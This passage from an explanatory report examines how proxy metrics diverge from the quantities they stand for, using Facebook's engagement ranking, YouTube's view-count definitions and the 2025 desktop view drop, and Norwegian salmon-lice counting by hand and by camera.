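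The proxy gap would therefore have existed even if nobody had changed their posts. Experiments on users can't measure how much the changed posts added to it. Suppose half of a party's posts are negative and the ranking gives a negative post twice the exposure of a positive one. Negative posts then make up 67% of what people see from the party. If the party responds by making 80% of its posts negative, as the Polish party said it did, the figure rises to 89%. If Facebook then gives a small test group a neutral ranking, those users still see 80% negative posts, because the party is writing for everybody else. The measured effect is nine percentage points, but the true increase since the ranking began to favour negative posts is 39 points, from 50% to 89%.

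With these numbers, the changed posts account for more of the increase than the ranking's selection does. But the factor of two is invented, and parties also turn negative for other reasons, such as a close election. Measuring the real effect would require counting the same parties' negative posts before and after January 2018, ideally on both Facebook and another platform. The evidence supports the view that the mismatch between comments and what people valued came first, and that the ranking's influence on what parties posted made it worse. If comments had been a good measure of what people valued, posts written to attract them would have been an improvement.

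### Effects on attitudes

It is less clear that engagement ranking changes what people believe. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed during the 2020 US election. These users spent much less time on the platforms, but their affective polarization (dislike of the other party and its supporters) did not change significantly. With the chronological feed, Facebook users saw less uncivil content but more content from untrustworthy sources. Another experiment in the same project, listed in Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, found that reshares increased exposure to political news without detectably changing opinions. Facebook had already altered several of the 2018 weights by then, so neither experiment tested the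 original formula.

Experiments that switch a ranking off may also miss effects it has already had. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned 4,965 X users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved towards conservative positions on policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations. People who switched from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one didn't move back, probably because the algorithm had led them to follow conservative activists, whose posts kept appearing in the chronological feed. Neither switch significantly changed affective polarization.

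Affective polarization did change in a ten-day experiment by Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), reported in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. They used a language model to find posts expressing partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes and moved those posts within the feeds of 1,256 X users. This doesn't contradict the chronological-feed result, because switching to chronological order changes many things at once, some of which may cancel out. Milli and colleagues note that moving hostile posts down didn't reduce how much people liked and shared.

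### What Facebook changed

Facebook's best-known correction was to lower the weight of the angry reaction. Merrill and Oremus (2021) report in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* that the company cut it from five points to four in 2018, then to one and a half in 2020 and to zero that September. "Love" and "sad" went to two. Data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation, less disturbing content and less graphic violence, and were just as active as before. Merrill and Oremus do not report the size of these effects. Staff had proposed lower weights for some reactions in July 2019, but the company decided at the last minute not to treat emotions differently.

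The steady activity isn't surprising. People clicked "angry" 429 million times a week, compared with 63 billion likes and 11 billion "loves". Even at five points each, angry reactions would have added less than 2% to the points from the other two. Angry reactions mattered because they were concentrated on bad posts. But the change still left arguments rewarded. With the new reaction weights, the political link in the earlier example still scores higher than the holiday photo, 1.35 to 0.70, because its comments still earn 30 points.

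Facebook also stopped counting single-character comments, which were worth 15 points each and which people had used to push posts up the feed. Facebook tried to demote some harmful posts by halving their scores, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit. An average post scored a few hundred, but a few scored as much as a billion and stayed at the top even after their scores were halved.

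In spring 2020 Facebook removed downstream MSI for posts about civic matters and health, after this reduced the spread of false content in early tests. Hagey and Horwitz don't say by how much. Staff wanted to extend the change to other posts. Anna Stepanov, who led the team, wrote that Zuckerberg was open to testing this but would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." That rule uses MSI to evaluate changes meant to correct problems with MSI. If many of the comments a change removes are hostile, the change will lower MSI even when it works as intended, and could be rejected for that reason.

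Facebook's internal note *Big Levers Ranking Experiment* gives a practical reason for extending the repair beyond civic posts. In many countries at risk of violence, the software that identified civic posts missed many of them, so a repair limited to civic posts didn't reach the ones it missed. The note proposed a one-month test of removing the term for all content, alongside two ways of slowing long chains of reshares. It describes the effects on misinformation as "proven" but doesn't quantify them.

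From 2021, Facebook put less emphasis on predicted comments and shares for political posts, and showed people less politics and news in general. Showing less news had its own drawback, because seeing news increases people's knowledge and reduces their misperceptions, according to research cited in *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025).

Surveys come closer to the intended quantity because they ask people what they want. Stepanov told CBS News that Facebook used them to adjust its ranking, but there is no published measurement of their effect. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) reports on a workshop of 18 experts, with seven major platforms represented. According to Milli and colleagues, the group agreed that using surveys in ranking can help keep users. These experts have seen internal data, but their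 opinion is less convincing than a published experiment. Few people answer surveys, so a platform has to train a model to predict the answers, and that model makes errors of its own.

Milli and colleagues also tried ranking by stated preference, keeping the ten tweets out of about 20 that each person most wanted to see. These tweets were less angry and less partisan than those Twitter's ranking chose. But almost all the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. A pool of only about 20 tweets may have contained few civil posts from opponents to show instead.

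As of March 2026, Meta's public descriptions still centre on prediction. Meta gathers the posts shared by a person's friends, groups and followed pages, then uses thousands of signals, including past likes, comments and shares, to predict which ones the person will find most interesting. Meta's *Facebook Feed Ranked Comments AI system* describes the aim of comment ranking as showing people what they will find "relevant and valuable", and the method as selecting what they are most likely to engage with.

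## YouTube: counting views

The number under a YouTube video is a count of plays. YouTube has redefined a play more than once, so the same number can mean different things in different years. For about a month in 2025, many plays on computers went uncounted, although the definition hadn't changed.

### What counts as a view

Since 24 August 2026, YouTube has counted a view in every format as soon as the first frame plays. A video that starts playing automatically when someone rests the cursor on its thumbnail counts as a view, but a static thumbnail does not (YouTube, 2026). YouTube keeps a stricter figure, "engaged views", for plays where the person clicked to watch or kept watching past the "initial seconds", though it doesn't specify how many seconds.

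Under the old rule for long videos, a playback counted as a view only if a person started it and it lasted for a minimum time, which YouTube never published. Many articles put the minimum at 30 seconds. PPC Land's *Explaining YouTube views* (2026) traces that figure to the rules for skippable ads, where an advertiser pays once somebody has watched 30 seconds. Some ad plays also add to the public view count.

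YouTube tries to remove plays that don't come from people. According to YouTube's *How engagement metrics are counted*, its systems may slow, freeze or change a count while they check it, and they discard "low-quality playbacks", such as one video running in several tabs or on several devices. A stricter filter counts fewer fake plays but probably also discards some real ones, because a family may be watching the same video on two screens. YouTube doesn't publish the rate of either error.

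Until August 2015, counters stopped at 301 while YouTube verified further views in batches, so anyone could see that it was checking. Outsiders still had trouble interpreting corrections, such as the one in December 2012 that removed about two billion views from the channels of large music companies. PPC Land recounts two explanations, which nobody reconciled. The Daily Dot reported a crackdown on fake views, while Billboard attributed most of the loss to YouTube no longer counting videos that had left those channels.

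YouTube once used its recommender, the software that picks which videos to suggest, to increase views. Today the public count matters most for sponsorship, in which a brand pays a creator directly. Geerling (2025), a technology YouTuber, describes in *Digging deeper into YouTube's view count discrepancy* sponsorship offers tied to a channel's average views per 90 days over its last 10 or 30 videos. YouTube's own payments to creators depend on engaged views and watch hours, and it charges advertisers by separate measures.

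### From views to watch time

Before 2012, a video's hits and likes largely determined its place in search results, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube Optimizes Search Results By Factoring In Time Watched* (2012). In September of that year, YouTube (2012) told creators that it now favoured videos that "drive watch time" because the old system had rewarded videos that attracted clicks, such as those with suggestive thumbnails, even if people abandoned them at once. The count was accurate, but a click showed only that the thumbnail had attracted a viewer, and creators had learnt to exploit this.

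YouTube changed its suggested videos in March 2012 and its search ranking that October. The new objective was the time a viewer would spend on the suggested video and on whatever they watched next. The table uses invented numbers to compare three videos, each shown to 1,000 people.

| Video | Views | Minutes watched per view | Minutes of other videos afterwards, per view | Total minutes on this video | Total minutes including later videos |
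|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading thumbnail | 100 | 0.5 | 1 | 50 | 150 |
| Long lecture | 30 | 10 | 1 | 300 | 330 |
| Comedy sketch | 60 | 2 | 6 | 120 | 480 |

A recommender that maximizes views would pick the video with the misleading thumbnail, one that maximizes time on the video itself would pick the lecture, and one that maximizes YouTube's new objective would pick the sketch.

Some creators misunderstood the objective and shortened their videos so that viewers would finish a larger share of them. Others made their videos longer to collect more minutes. YouTube told both groups that this might not help, since a short video doesn't necessarily lead to a longer session and viewers stop watching a padded one. These responses show how quickly creators adapt to a new count, even one they have misread.

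YouTube reported that total viewing time rose immediately and kept rising, though it gave no figures. Softpedia reported that monthly views had been falling since January and that total time on the site had fallen too, while the average view had lengthened from 3.39 to 3.95 minutes. With views 17% longer, total time rises only if the number of views falls by less than about 14%. In both accounts, people clicked less and watched longer per view, but the accounts conflict on total time, which YouTube wanted to increase. Views also began falling two months before the March change, so that change can't explain all of the decline.

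The 2012 change did not alter the definition of a view, so people could still compare old and new totals as counts of plays. But a fall in views was no longer good evidence that people were watching less.

Watch time is also an imperfect measure of satisfaction. YouTube reasoned that people who watch more are happier with what they've found. That is often true, but people also spend evenings on videos they later wish they had skipped. Facebook cited research against passive video watching when it moved to weighted interactions six years later.

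### Shorts and the first frame

Shorts are YouTube's vertical videos of up to three minutes, which people swipe through in a feed. From 31 March 2025, YouTube counted a view each time a Short started or replayed, with no minimum watch time. It kept the old measure in creators' analytics as "engaged views" and continued to use it for pay and admission to its revenue-sharing programme.

A Short now gains one view but no engaged view when someone swipes away as soon as it begins. If someone lets it loop three times, it gains three views but only one engaged view, because engaged views exclude loops, according to PPC Land's *YouTube counts views from the first frame across all formats* (2026).

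The new rule made the view count a more accurate measure of starts, because YouTube no longer discards short plays, but a much worse measure of how many people chose to watch. It also brought Shorts into line with TikTok and Instagram Reels, which also count plays, and Digiday found that brands welcomed being able to compare the three. However, Shorts views from before and after the change are not directly comparable. A creator whose Shorts views jumped in April 2025 couldn't tell from the public number whether more people were watching, and had to look at engaged views instead.

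In August 2026 YouTube extended the rule of counting a view from the first frame to long videos and live streams. The company explained that creators wanted an end to "metric confusion" (Schoon, 2026, *YouTube now counts video views immediately, ‘from the very first frame’*). Older videos kept their existing totals, so the count for a video from 2020 now combines plays recorded under two rules and doesn't show how many were recorded under each.

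Podtrac, which ranks podcasts, is one of two companies that have measured the difference. It examined 84.2 million views from the first week of the new rule. Rijo (2026) reports in *Podtrac says YouTube's new view count overstates podcast attention by 36%* that 64% of views of podcast episodes were engaged, compared with 58% of views of other videos on the same channels. Podtrac's figures also resolve a contradiction in YouTube's help pages, one of which still described engaged views of long videos as identical to views.

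Agentio, an advertising company, analysed more than 75,000 videos and found that 60% of public views were engaged. In *How New YouTube View Rules Are Impacting Music Marketing*, Houghton (2026) calculates that a sponsor paying $30 per thousand public views is therefore paying $50 per thousand engaged views. Houghton calls this overpaying by up to 67%, but that assumes the sponsor keeps paying the old price per view. A sponsor who cuts the price to $18 per thousand public views still pays $30 per thousand engaged views.

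Feed autoplay accounted for 77% of the gap that Agentio found. YouTube's software selects the videos in each person's feed, so it can raise a video's public view count by placing the video where it will autoplay. The number of opportunities, *M* in the equation, now depends heavily on the recommender, and a high view count may mostly reflect what YouTube chose to promote.

Since 16 November 2026, the public count has also included an estimate of the extra viewers when people watch together on a television, according to Press Publish's *YouTube Changed What Counts as Views (Again)* (2026). These "co-views" don't affect creators' earnings from YouTube. When only creators could see the estimate, YouTube said it came from a model based on demographic patterns, video genre and viewing times. PPC Land's *YouTube estimates three TV viewers where analytics counted one device* notes that YouTube gave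 no margin of error. The estimate may be closer to the number of viewers than one view per television was, but it makes a video's 2026 total even harder to compare with its 2025 total, especially if most of its audience watches on televisions.

### The desktop views that went missing

In August 2025 many creators saw their views drop sharply. Geerling (2025), whose views fell by 40–50% in a month, acknowledged in *YouTube views are down (don't panic)* that his videos might have got worse, but other channels had the same drop at the same time. Another YouTuber, Josh Strife Hayes, noticed that views on televisions, phones and tablets were steady while views on computers had fallen by around 50%, according to 9to5Google's *YouTube addresses lower view counts*.

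If viewers had lost interest, likes, comments and ad revenue would also have fallen. Geerling's held steady, so his revenue per thousand views almost doubled. On the gaming channel Bellular News, views per like fell from 26.4 to 15.36. Either its viewers had suddenly started liking videos much more often, or YouTube was not counting many of their views.

The steady revenue is weak evidence that viewers stayed. People who block ads bring in little ad revenue, so revenue would have barely changed even if all of them had stopped watching. But they can still press "like", and the steady likes and comments make it implausible that the audience shrank.

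Those measures can't rule out a purge of fake views, though. Automated plays bring few likes and little revenue, and programs that collect data from YouTube often run in desktop browsers. If YouTube had started filtering out automated plays, creators would have seen much the same pattern. The table shows how the explanations differ in what should happen later.

| Explanation | Views on computers | Views on phones and TVs | Likes and comments | Ad revenue | Views on computers by late September |
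|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audience lost interest | Fall | Fall | Fall | Falls | Stay low |
| People with ad blockers left | Fall | Steady | Fall | Nearly steady | Stay low |
| YouTube removed automated views | Fall | Steady | Steady | Steady | Stay low |
| Ad blockers stopped the counting request | Fall | Steady | Steady | Steady | Recover after the block ends |
| What creators saw | Fell by about half | Steady | Steady | Steady | Recovered |

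While a video plays, the player sends background requests that report the playback to YouTube. Search Engine Journal's *YouTube View Drops Likely Tied To Ad-Block List Change* explains that if an ad blocker stops the relevant request, a person can watch the whole video without YouTube recording a view. Bing similarly lost click reports when browsers cancelled them.

Ad blockers rely on shared lists of requests to block, mostly written by volunteers. TechRadar's *Google says adblockers caused YouTube views count to drop* gives the dates from AdGuard, which makes ad-blocking software. On 11 August, the maintainers of EasyList, a widely used list, added a rule against one of YouTube's requests, and they disabled it on 10 September. Another list, for the blocker uBlock, had a similar rule from 10 to 17 September. By 19 September, Geerling's desktop views were almost back to their level before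 10 August. If YouTube had removed the missing views as fake, they would probably not have returned in the same week that the last rule disappeared.

PPC Land's *YouTube clarifies view drops amid algorithm concerns* reports that Bellular News found computers' share of its computer and mobile traffic fell from 56% in July to 39.3% after 13 August. If mobile views held steady, computer views fell by about half, which matches what Hayes saw. But that would reduce the combined total by only a little over a quarter, less than the 42% fall in the channel's views per like. The traffic shares and the views-per-like figure may cover different videos, or something else may also have lowered the channel's views.

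YouTube was slow to endorse the explanation. On 14 September it told creators that its "viewership systems are working correctly" and listed several possible causes, including the end of summer and competition from other videos, adding that ad blockers "can impact the accuracy of reported view counts." Its liaison to creators later wrote that "the change wasn't on YouTube's side" and called the filter list the most common explanation they had seen. Geerling took this as confirmation, which slightly overstates what the liaison wrote. YouTube's statements are still consistent with the diagnosis, because its servers could have counted every report they received and still missed half the views on computers.

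This was distribution shift. Recall fell because volunteers outside YouTube changed a list, not because of anything the recommender or the creators did. If the drop had lasted, it could have led to policy influence. Geerling worried that creators would stop making videos for technical audiences, whose views had become less likely to count.

Removing the rules restored the count for later views, without any change to the definition of a view. YouTube had denied that anything was wrong with its systems, so it probably didn't add the missing views back. Desktop view counts that include those weeks therefore understate the audience, which skews comparisons over time and between channels. A technology channel lost far more views than a fashion channel with the same number of viewers. Likes, or views on phones and televisions, are a better measure of the audience for that period.

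### What YouTube optimizes for now

YouTube doesn't publish the formula behind its recommendations. Fortune (2019) reported that YouTube had new measures of success after criticism of harmful videos, but the company wouldn't discuss them or say whether it had abandoned watch time. Tubular Labs' *What Is YouTube Watch Time?* describes viewer satisfaction as the broader aim, with surveys, likes and shares used alongside watch time. That is plausible, but Tubular Labs sells video analytics and has no special access to the formula.

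YouTube said in August 2026 that counting views from the first frame would not change recommendations, and that most of its analytics would still rely on engaged views. If so, a creator who collects millions of one-second plays gets a higher view count to show sponsors, but no extra pay from YouTube and no better placement in recommendations.

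## Salmon farms: counting parasites against a legal limit

Salmon lice are small crustaceans that feed on the skin of salmon and trout. They breed in large numbers on the fish in Norway's open sea cages, and their larvae drift out and infect wild salmon and sea trout. Norwegian law therefore limits the number of adult female lice, the ones that produce eggs, to an average of 0.5 per farmed fish. The people who report this count want to keep it low, which is not true of counts of queries, comments and views.

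The limit dates from January 2000, and a farm that exceeds it must act within two weeks, according to *Time-series clustering of cage-level sea lice data*. Regulators later cut it to 0.2 for six weeks each spring, from week 16 to week 21 in the south and from week 21 to week 26 in the northern areas of Nordland, Troms and Finnmark. Young wild salmon leave the rivers and swim past the farms in spring. Lice at these levels rarely harm the farmed fish, according to *A Colorimetric Approach for Detecting a Selected Fecal Cortisol Metabolite*, so the limit mainly protects fish that the farmer doesn't own.

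Exceeding the legal limit for lice means treating the salmon, which costs money and increases the risk of death among fish already weakened by other infections, according to Barrett, Oldham and colleagues (2022), in *Declining size-at-harvest in Norwegian salmon aquaculture*. Reported counts are also used in the models behind Norway's "traffic light" system, which determines where the industry may grow. The intended quantity is the threat to wild fish, the detector is a farm worker who counts lice on a sample of salmon, and the policy is the company that runs the farm. The company employs the worker and pays for treatment, so it gains when lice go uncounted.

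### Counting by hand

Each week farm staff take about 20 fish from each cage, or 10 in some seasons. They crowd the fish with a net, lift them into a tank of anaesthetic and examine each one out of the water for about 30 seconds. They sort the lice into adult females, other mobile lice (adult males and adolescents of both sexes) and young lice still fixed in place. The farm reports one average per group for the whole site.

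Twenty fish is a small sample from a cage that may hold many thousands. Bui, Folkedal and colleagues measured the resulting error for Norway's Institute of Marine Research in *Standardisation of manual louse counts for validation of automatic camera systems* (2024). They worked in four small research cages in autumn 2023 and four full-sized cages on a commercial farm in 2024. The table gives the standard error as a percentage of the average count.

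| Fish counted per cage | Research cages | Commercial farm |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22.8% | 36.1% |
| 20 | 16.6% | 27.0% |
| 30 | 13.4% | 22.2% |

At the commercial farm's error rate, a 20-fish sample from a cage with a true average of 0.5 would usually give a figure between about 0.24 and 0.76. The relative error is larger when lice are scarce. At 0.2 adult females per fish, 20 fish carry four on average. Even if lice settled on fish at random, the standard deviation would be two lice, or 50% of that count. In practice lice cluster on some fish, which increases the error further.

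If staff sample ten similar cages independently and average the counts, a 27% error per cage shrinks to about 8.5% for the farm. But averaging reduces only random error, and hand counts are also consistently too low, because some lice fall off before the count and counters overlook some of the rest.

In four crowding trials that Bui and colleagues cite, an average of 8% of adult female lice and 20% of the youngest mobile lice came off while the fish were crowded. More come off in the anaesthetic, where losses at the commercial farm ranged from 10% of fixed lice to 29% of small mobile ones. Staff can recover the lice lost in the anaesthetic if they strain the water through a sieve.

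To find out how many lice people miss when counting, the researchers counted the lice on the same fish twice, once quickly in the air and once under water in a shallow tub with a bright headlamp. Water removes the glare and surface tension that hide small lice. *Referansemetode for manuell lusetelling (AutoSOP)*, a guide from the same institute, Havforskningsinstituttet, reports that experienced counters working in the air found 50% of the small mobile lice found under water, about 75% of the large mobile lice and 93% of the adult females.

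Counters overlook few of the lice that matter for the limit, but some lice fall off before the count. Suppose that 8% of adult females fall off during crowding, an assumed 15% of the rest fall off in an unchecked tank, and the counter finds 93% of those that remain. Recall, the share of adult females counted, is then about 0.73, and a farm that reports 0.2 adult females per fish has about 0.27. This undercount is detector error, and it would exist even if farms had nothing to gain from low counts.

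### Counts that stop at the limit

Farms have something to gain from low counts, and this seems to affect the numbers they report. In *Targets and measures*, Jeong, Arriagada and Revie (2023) tested Goodhart's law on public data from Norway and British Columbia. In Norway, reported levels of adult female lice dropped off unexpectedly sharply around 0.5 and 0.2, most strongly in the south and in the most recent years. In British Columbia, where the limit is three mobile lice per fish, they found little that looked odd.

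Early treatment can't easily explain a sharp drop in counts just above the limit, because the measurement is too noisy. Farmers have good reason to treat their fish before they reach the limit, which should make levels just above it less common. But that decline would be gradual, and sampling error would blur it further. If a farm's true average is 0.48 and its standard error is 8.5%, about three in ten honestly reported counts will come out above 0.5.

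But a sharp edge doesn't prove that anybody invented numbers. A manager who gets 0.53 might send staff to count another 20 fish, get 0.46 and report the second figure. If managers order recounts only after high results, the reports will bunch under the limit even if every count is honest. Staff might also hurry when they expect a bad result, or leave out lice they aren't sure are adult females.

The second piece of evidence, which concerns that last possibility, is the share of females among adult salmon lice. It was about 43% in the British Columbia reports but only about 20% in Norway's. In British Columbia both sexes count towards the limit, so a farm gains nothing by recording a female as a male, but in Norway only adult females count. If the true share were 43% in both places, Norwegian counters would have to record 23 of every 43 adult females as males, or leave about two thirds of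 the females out of the count, to arrive at 20%.

These figures are probably too high. Norwegian farms report adult males together with adolescents, so the number of adult males has to be estimated. Male lice also mature sooner than females, so frequent treatment, which keeps the louse population young, would lower the female share. Many Norwegian farms also stock cleaner fish, which eat lice and tend to prefer the large females. The low female share is therefore weaker evidence of biased counting than the sharp edges are. Together they make it likely that the limit influences the count, but they don't show how much of that influence is deliberate.

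### Audits in British Columbia

Government inspectors in British Columbia sometimes audit the counts, which allows a more direct test. Godwin, Krkošek and colleagues fitted a model of louse population growth to the companies' monthly counts in *Bias in self-reported parasite data from the salmon farming industry* and compared months with and without an audit. According to Fish Farming Expert's *Claims of under-reported lice numbers are inaccurate and unsupported*, counts of salmon lice were 1.18 times as high in audit months, and counts of a smaller species, *Caligus clemensi*, were 1.95 times as high. Without an inspector, staff therefore reported about 85% of the salmon lice and 51% of the *Caligus* they would have reported with one.

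Larry Dill, an emeritus professor quoted in Simon Fraser University's *Study suggests sea lice on salmon is under reported* (2020), concluded that industry counts are "much less accurate when someone's not looking over their shoulders." The data fit that conclusion better than the further suggestion that companies undercount to avoid paying for treatment. The limit applies to salmon lice, so a company trying to stay under it should undercount those most, but the gap was much larger for the species that has no limit and is harder to see. Carelessness explains this better than a plan to evade the rule.

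It also explains how British Columbia's counts can show an audit effect but no sharp break at the legal limit. Tired or hurried staff miss lice whether there are few or many, while staff trying to keep reported counts under the limit have a reason to miss lice only when the count is near it.

The companies rejected the study as inaccurate and unsupported. In a statement reported by Dawson, Canada's fisheries department replied that no farm had broken its licence conditions during the 2020 migration season. This reply is weak because a farm's compliance depends largely on the counts in dispute. If unaudited counts are too low by a factor of 1.18, any farm that reported between about 2.55 and 3 salmon lice per fish was over the limit. The statement may still be right about most farms, since a farm that reports one louse per fish is well under the limit even after the correction.

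A better objection is that inspectors may have happened to visit when lice were abundant. The population model is meant to correct for this by predicting how many lice each farm should have had anyway, although no model does so perfectly. The audits were also arranged in advance, so a company could treat its fish beforehand, which would lower the audited count and make the measured gap too small.

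Norway's industry has also used its counts to defend itself. In May 2023 researchers found heavily infested wild sea trout deep in a western fjord system. The industry association Sjømat Norge replied that farms were being wrongly blamed, because lice numbers in the cages were the lowest for many years (Fish Farming Expert's *Lice numbers have not been this low for many years*). Low counts would be good evidence if they were accurate, but farms with a true level well above 0.2 could have reported the same figures. The argument also relies on lice per fish, while wild fish are exposed to larvae from all the lice in the fjord. Many cages with a few lice per fish can release as many larvae as a smaller number of heavily infested cages.

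### How a camera counts lice

Underwater cameras could remove much of the error in hand counts. They can examine thousands of fish a day without catching any, so no lice fall off in the net. Several companies sell them. Bui and colleagues describe the system from OptoScale, a Norwegian supplier, which works in steps:

1. A trained model finds each fish in the video and crops the image around it.
2. A pair of cameras measures the distance to the fish, as two eyes do, and the software rejects fish that are out of focus.
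3. The software rejects images that are too poor for finding lice.
4. A second model marks each louse as an adult female salmon louse, another mobile salmon louse or *Caligus elongatus*, a related species that is common in Norway.
5. The software traces the outline of the fish and discards any louse outside it, which presumably belongs to another fish.
6. It counts each louse inside the outline twice, to allow for the side that the camera can't see, and each louse on the edge once.

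Lice on the edge are counted once because a camera could see them from either side. Suppose the software accepts 1,000 images and finds 180 adult females inside the outlines and 20 on the edges. The estimate is 2 × 180 + 20 = 380 lice, or 0.38 per fish.

The doubling assumes that lice are equally common on both sides of a fish. If a camera records left and right sides equally often, an imbalance cancels out. But caged salmon tend to circle in one direction, so a fixed camera may record mostly one side, and any difference between the sides would then bias the count.

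The cameras are also unlikely to identify young, fixed lice reliably. These lice don't count towards the limit, but finding them gives the farmer early warning. The software can misidentify *Caligus* as mobile salmon lice. A camera far from the main school may photograph fish that aren't typical of the school, although in one test, moving a camera from 6 metres to between 8 and 11 metres made no consistent difference to the long-term trend.

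### The trials of 2023 and 2024

To test the cameras, Bui and colleagues needed a better reference count than the farms' own, so they used what they call a standardised count. A trained counter holds the anaesthetised fish under water, searches it systematically by headlamp and picks off the mobile lice with tweezers to avoid counting any twice. Afterwards the team sieves the tank for lice that fell off. The count takes about a minute per fish instead of half a minute. In each round, the researchers counted 100 fish per cage in the research cages and usually 60 per cage on the commercial farm, though only about 30 in the last round there.

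For adult females, the camera's counts had a correlation of 0.981 with the standardised counts and 0.686 with the farms' ordinary counts, where 1 means that two measures rise and fall in perfect proportion. For mobile lice, the correlations were 0.924 and 0.756. The camera's counts therefore largely agreed with the standardised counts about which cages had more lice and when, and agreed less well with the farms' counts.

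Some of that difference comes from sample size. Farm staff counted 10 to 20 fish per cage and the researchers usually counted 60 or 100, so the farm figures would have been noisier even with identical methods. On the commercial farm, Bui and colleagues split their own samples into two sets of 30 fish from the same cage on the same day, and the correlation between the sets was only 0.82 for adult females. A careful count of 15 fish could hardly have done better, so 0.686 doesn't prove that the staff counted carelessly.

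Correlation also doesn't measure bias. A camera that always found half of the lice would correlate perfectly with the true count. In these trials, the camera recorded about 0.74 more adult females for each additional one in the standardised counts, and about 1.38 more for each additional one in the farm counts. Its counts were somewhat higher than the standardised counts when there was less than one adult female per fish, perhaps because no lice had fallen off, and lower when there were more. At very high levels lice crowd together, and the software may miss some.

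Levels in the trials ranged from zero to seven adult females per fish, but in spring a farm needs to tell 0.25 from 0.15, which is harder than telling seven from one. Bui and colleagues suggest, as a simple test, that a working system should achieve a correlation above 0.80 with standardised counts. That is a reasonable minimum, but a regulator enforcing a limit of 0.2 also needs to know the average error at levels near 0.2.

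OptoScale took part in the project, supplying all the cameras and the counts from them, and one of its employees co-wrote the report. Both sites were in one municipality, Austevoll, on the west coast. The report includes results that are unflattering to the company, such as poor performance on *Caligus* and the failure described next, which counts in the report's favour. Still, one system achieved the 0.981 with its maker's help, and another supplier's cameras may do much worse.

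### Algae and the spring limit

OptoScale's images went through two versions of a lice-detection model, one built for clear water and one for murky water. In winter, when visibility exceeded 12 metres, the clear-water model matched the standardised counts. When visibility in the research cages fell below 6 metres, the clear-water model found only about one in five mobile lice. The murky-water model matched the standardised counts well throughout both trials.

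This distribution shift cut recall to about 0.2. On the commercial farm, the water became cloudier from spring into summer as algae grew, and the clear-water model began to undercount lice there too.

The limit drops to 0.2 in spring, when young salmon migrate, so the most important counts of the year come just as algae blooms begin to obscure the cameras' view. If the clear-water model also had a recall of 0.2 for adult females (the published figure is for mobile lice), a farm with 0.9 per fish, more than four times the limit, would record 0.18 and pass.

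A company with access to both versions could also use its choice of model to influence policy. It could keep the clear-water version running into May and truthfully say that its system had matched hand counts all winter, so testing in a tank, or in cages in winter, isn't enough. The image-quality score that OptoScale's software calculates may help. It closely followed measured visibility in the research cages, so an inspector could use it to tell when a camera was working outside the conditions it was tested in.

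### Tuning a camera to farm counts

When the Institute of Marine Research began its project, every Norwegian farm allowed to report camera counts had gained permission by showing that those counts agreed well with hand counts from the same cages. A supplier can therefore pass the test by copying the hand counts' errors.

Suppose a cage has a true average of *L* adult females per fish. Hand counts find a share *h* of them and the camera finds a share *c*. A supplier who wants the two to agree multiplies the camera's figure by *h*/*c*:

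$$cL \times \frac{h}{c} = hL$$

The camera's recall cancels out, leaving only the bias of the hand count. The table shows this for a hypothetical case in which the hand count finds 60% of the lice and the camera finds 90%.

| True adult females per fish | Hand count | Camera before tuning | Camera after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.36 |

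In the second row, the untuned camera correctly shows that the cage is over the spring limit of 0.2, but the tuned camera doesn't. The tuned camera's figures are still less noisy than a hand count because it records far more fish, and this makes them look more trustworthy than they are.

The University of Bergen master's thesis *Fallacy of a correction factor in automated computer vision-based lice counting* shows how this might happen in practice. It used images from Stingray Marine Solutions, a company that also uses lasers to kill lice, and people had checked the lice in these images. The aim was to find the factor that would convert counts from one side of a fish into the hand counts that farms had reported. Since a camera captures only one side, the expected factor was well above one, and about two if hand counts were complete, but the best-fitting factor was below one, which lowered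 the camera's counts.

The fitted factor probably overstates how much farms undercounted lice. It implies that they reported fewer lice on whole fish than people could see on one side, and so less than half the true number. The thesis compared image samples about as small as the hand samples, and random error in the camera's figures pulls an estimated factor towards zero. Random error would have to make up more than half of the variation in those figures to turn a true factor of two into a factor below one, which is possible with 20 fish and few lice. Lice lost in handling would lower the factor further. Whatever the causes, applying the fitted factor would make a camera report fewer lice than it had detected.

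A supplier may also lose sales if it reports higher counts than a rival, even when its counts are correct. Bui and colleagues report that some farmers fear cameras will find more lice and force them to treat earlier.

### Remedies as of 2026

Norway has no approved method of automatic counting. Since 2020 the Norwegian Food Safety Authority, Mattilsynet, has instead exempted individual companies from hand counting, so some of the official figures come from cameras. Two of its officials, Djupevåg and Rokkones (2025), reported in *Status automatisk lusetelling* that about 30 companies were exempt in 2024, using seven different systems. They also said that accuracy varied widely and that not all the systems counted well enough.

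The 2024 conditions included two useful safeguards. Systems had to show the lice level both before and after calibration, which would reveal a downward adjustment like the one in the table, and a hand count made under inspection could override the camera. The conditions proposed for 2025 list neither safeguard, only a requirement that suppliers agree to join government research. Few suppliers had volunteered for the two projects then under way, according to SalmonBusiness' *Dispensation for automatic lice counters now tied to participation in govt research* (2024), so the authority had a reason to require this. But research takes years, and the calibration figures would be useful in the meantime.

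#### A better reference count

Bui and colleagues turned their method into a draft procedure for testing any camera, *Standard operasjonsprosedyre for manuell lusetelling til validering av automatisk telling* (2024). It recommends standardised counts of 30 fish from each of at least four cages every other week for six months, or at least 1,560 fish in all. The test must cover spring and summer and preferably include a treatment, with counts just before and after it. The supplier must not train its model on images from the test period, because the model would then score better on those images than on new ones.

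This deals with the tuning problem, because a camera tuned to match standardised counts inherits a much smaller bias. According to the procedure, standardised counts are often twice as high as ordinary farm counts. They still miss lice that fall off during crowding, and how staff catch the fish affects which ones they get. In a test of one passive method, in which salmon jump into a holding area, the captured fish carried three times as many lice as the others.

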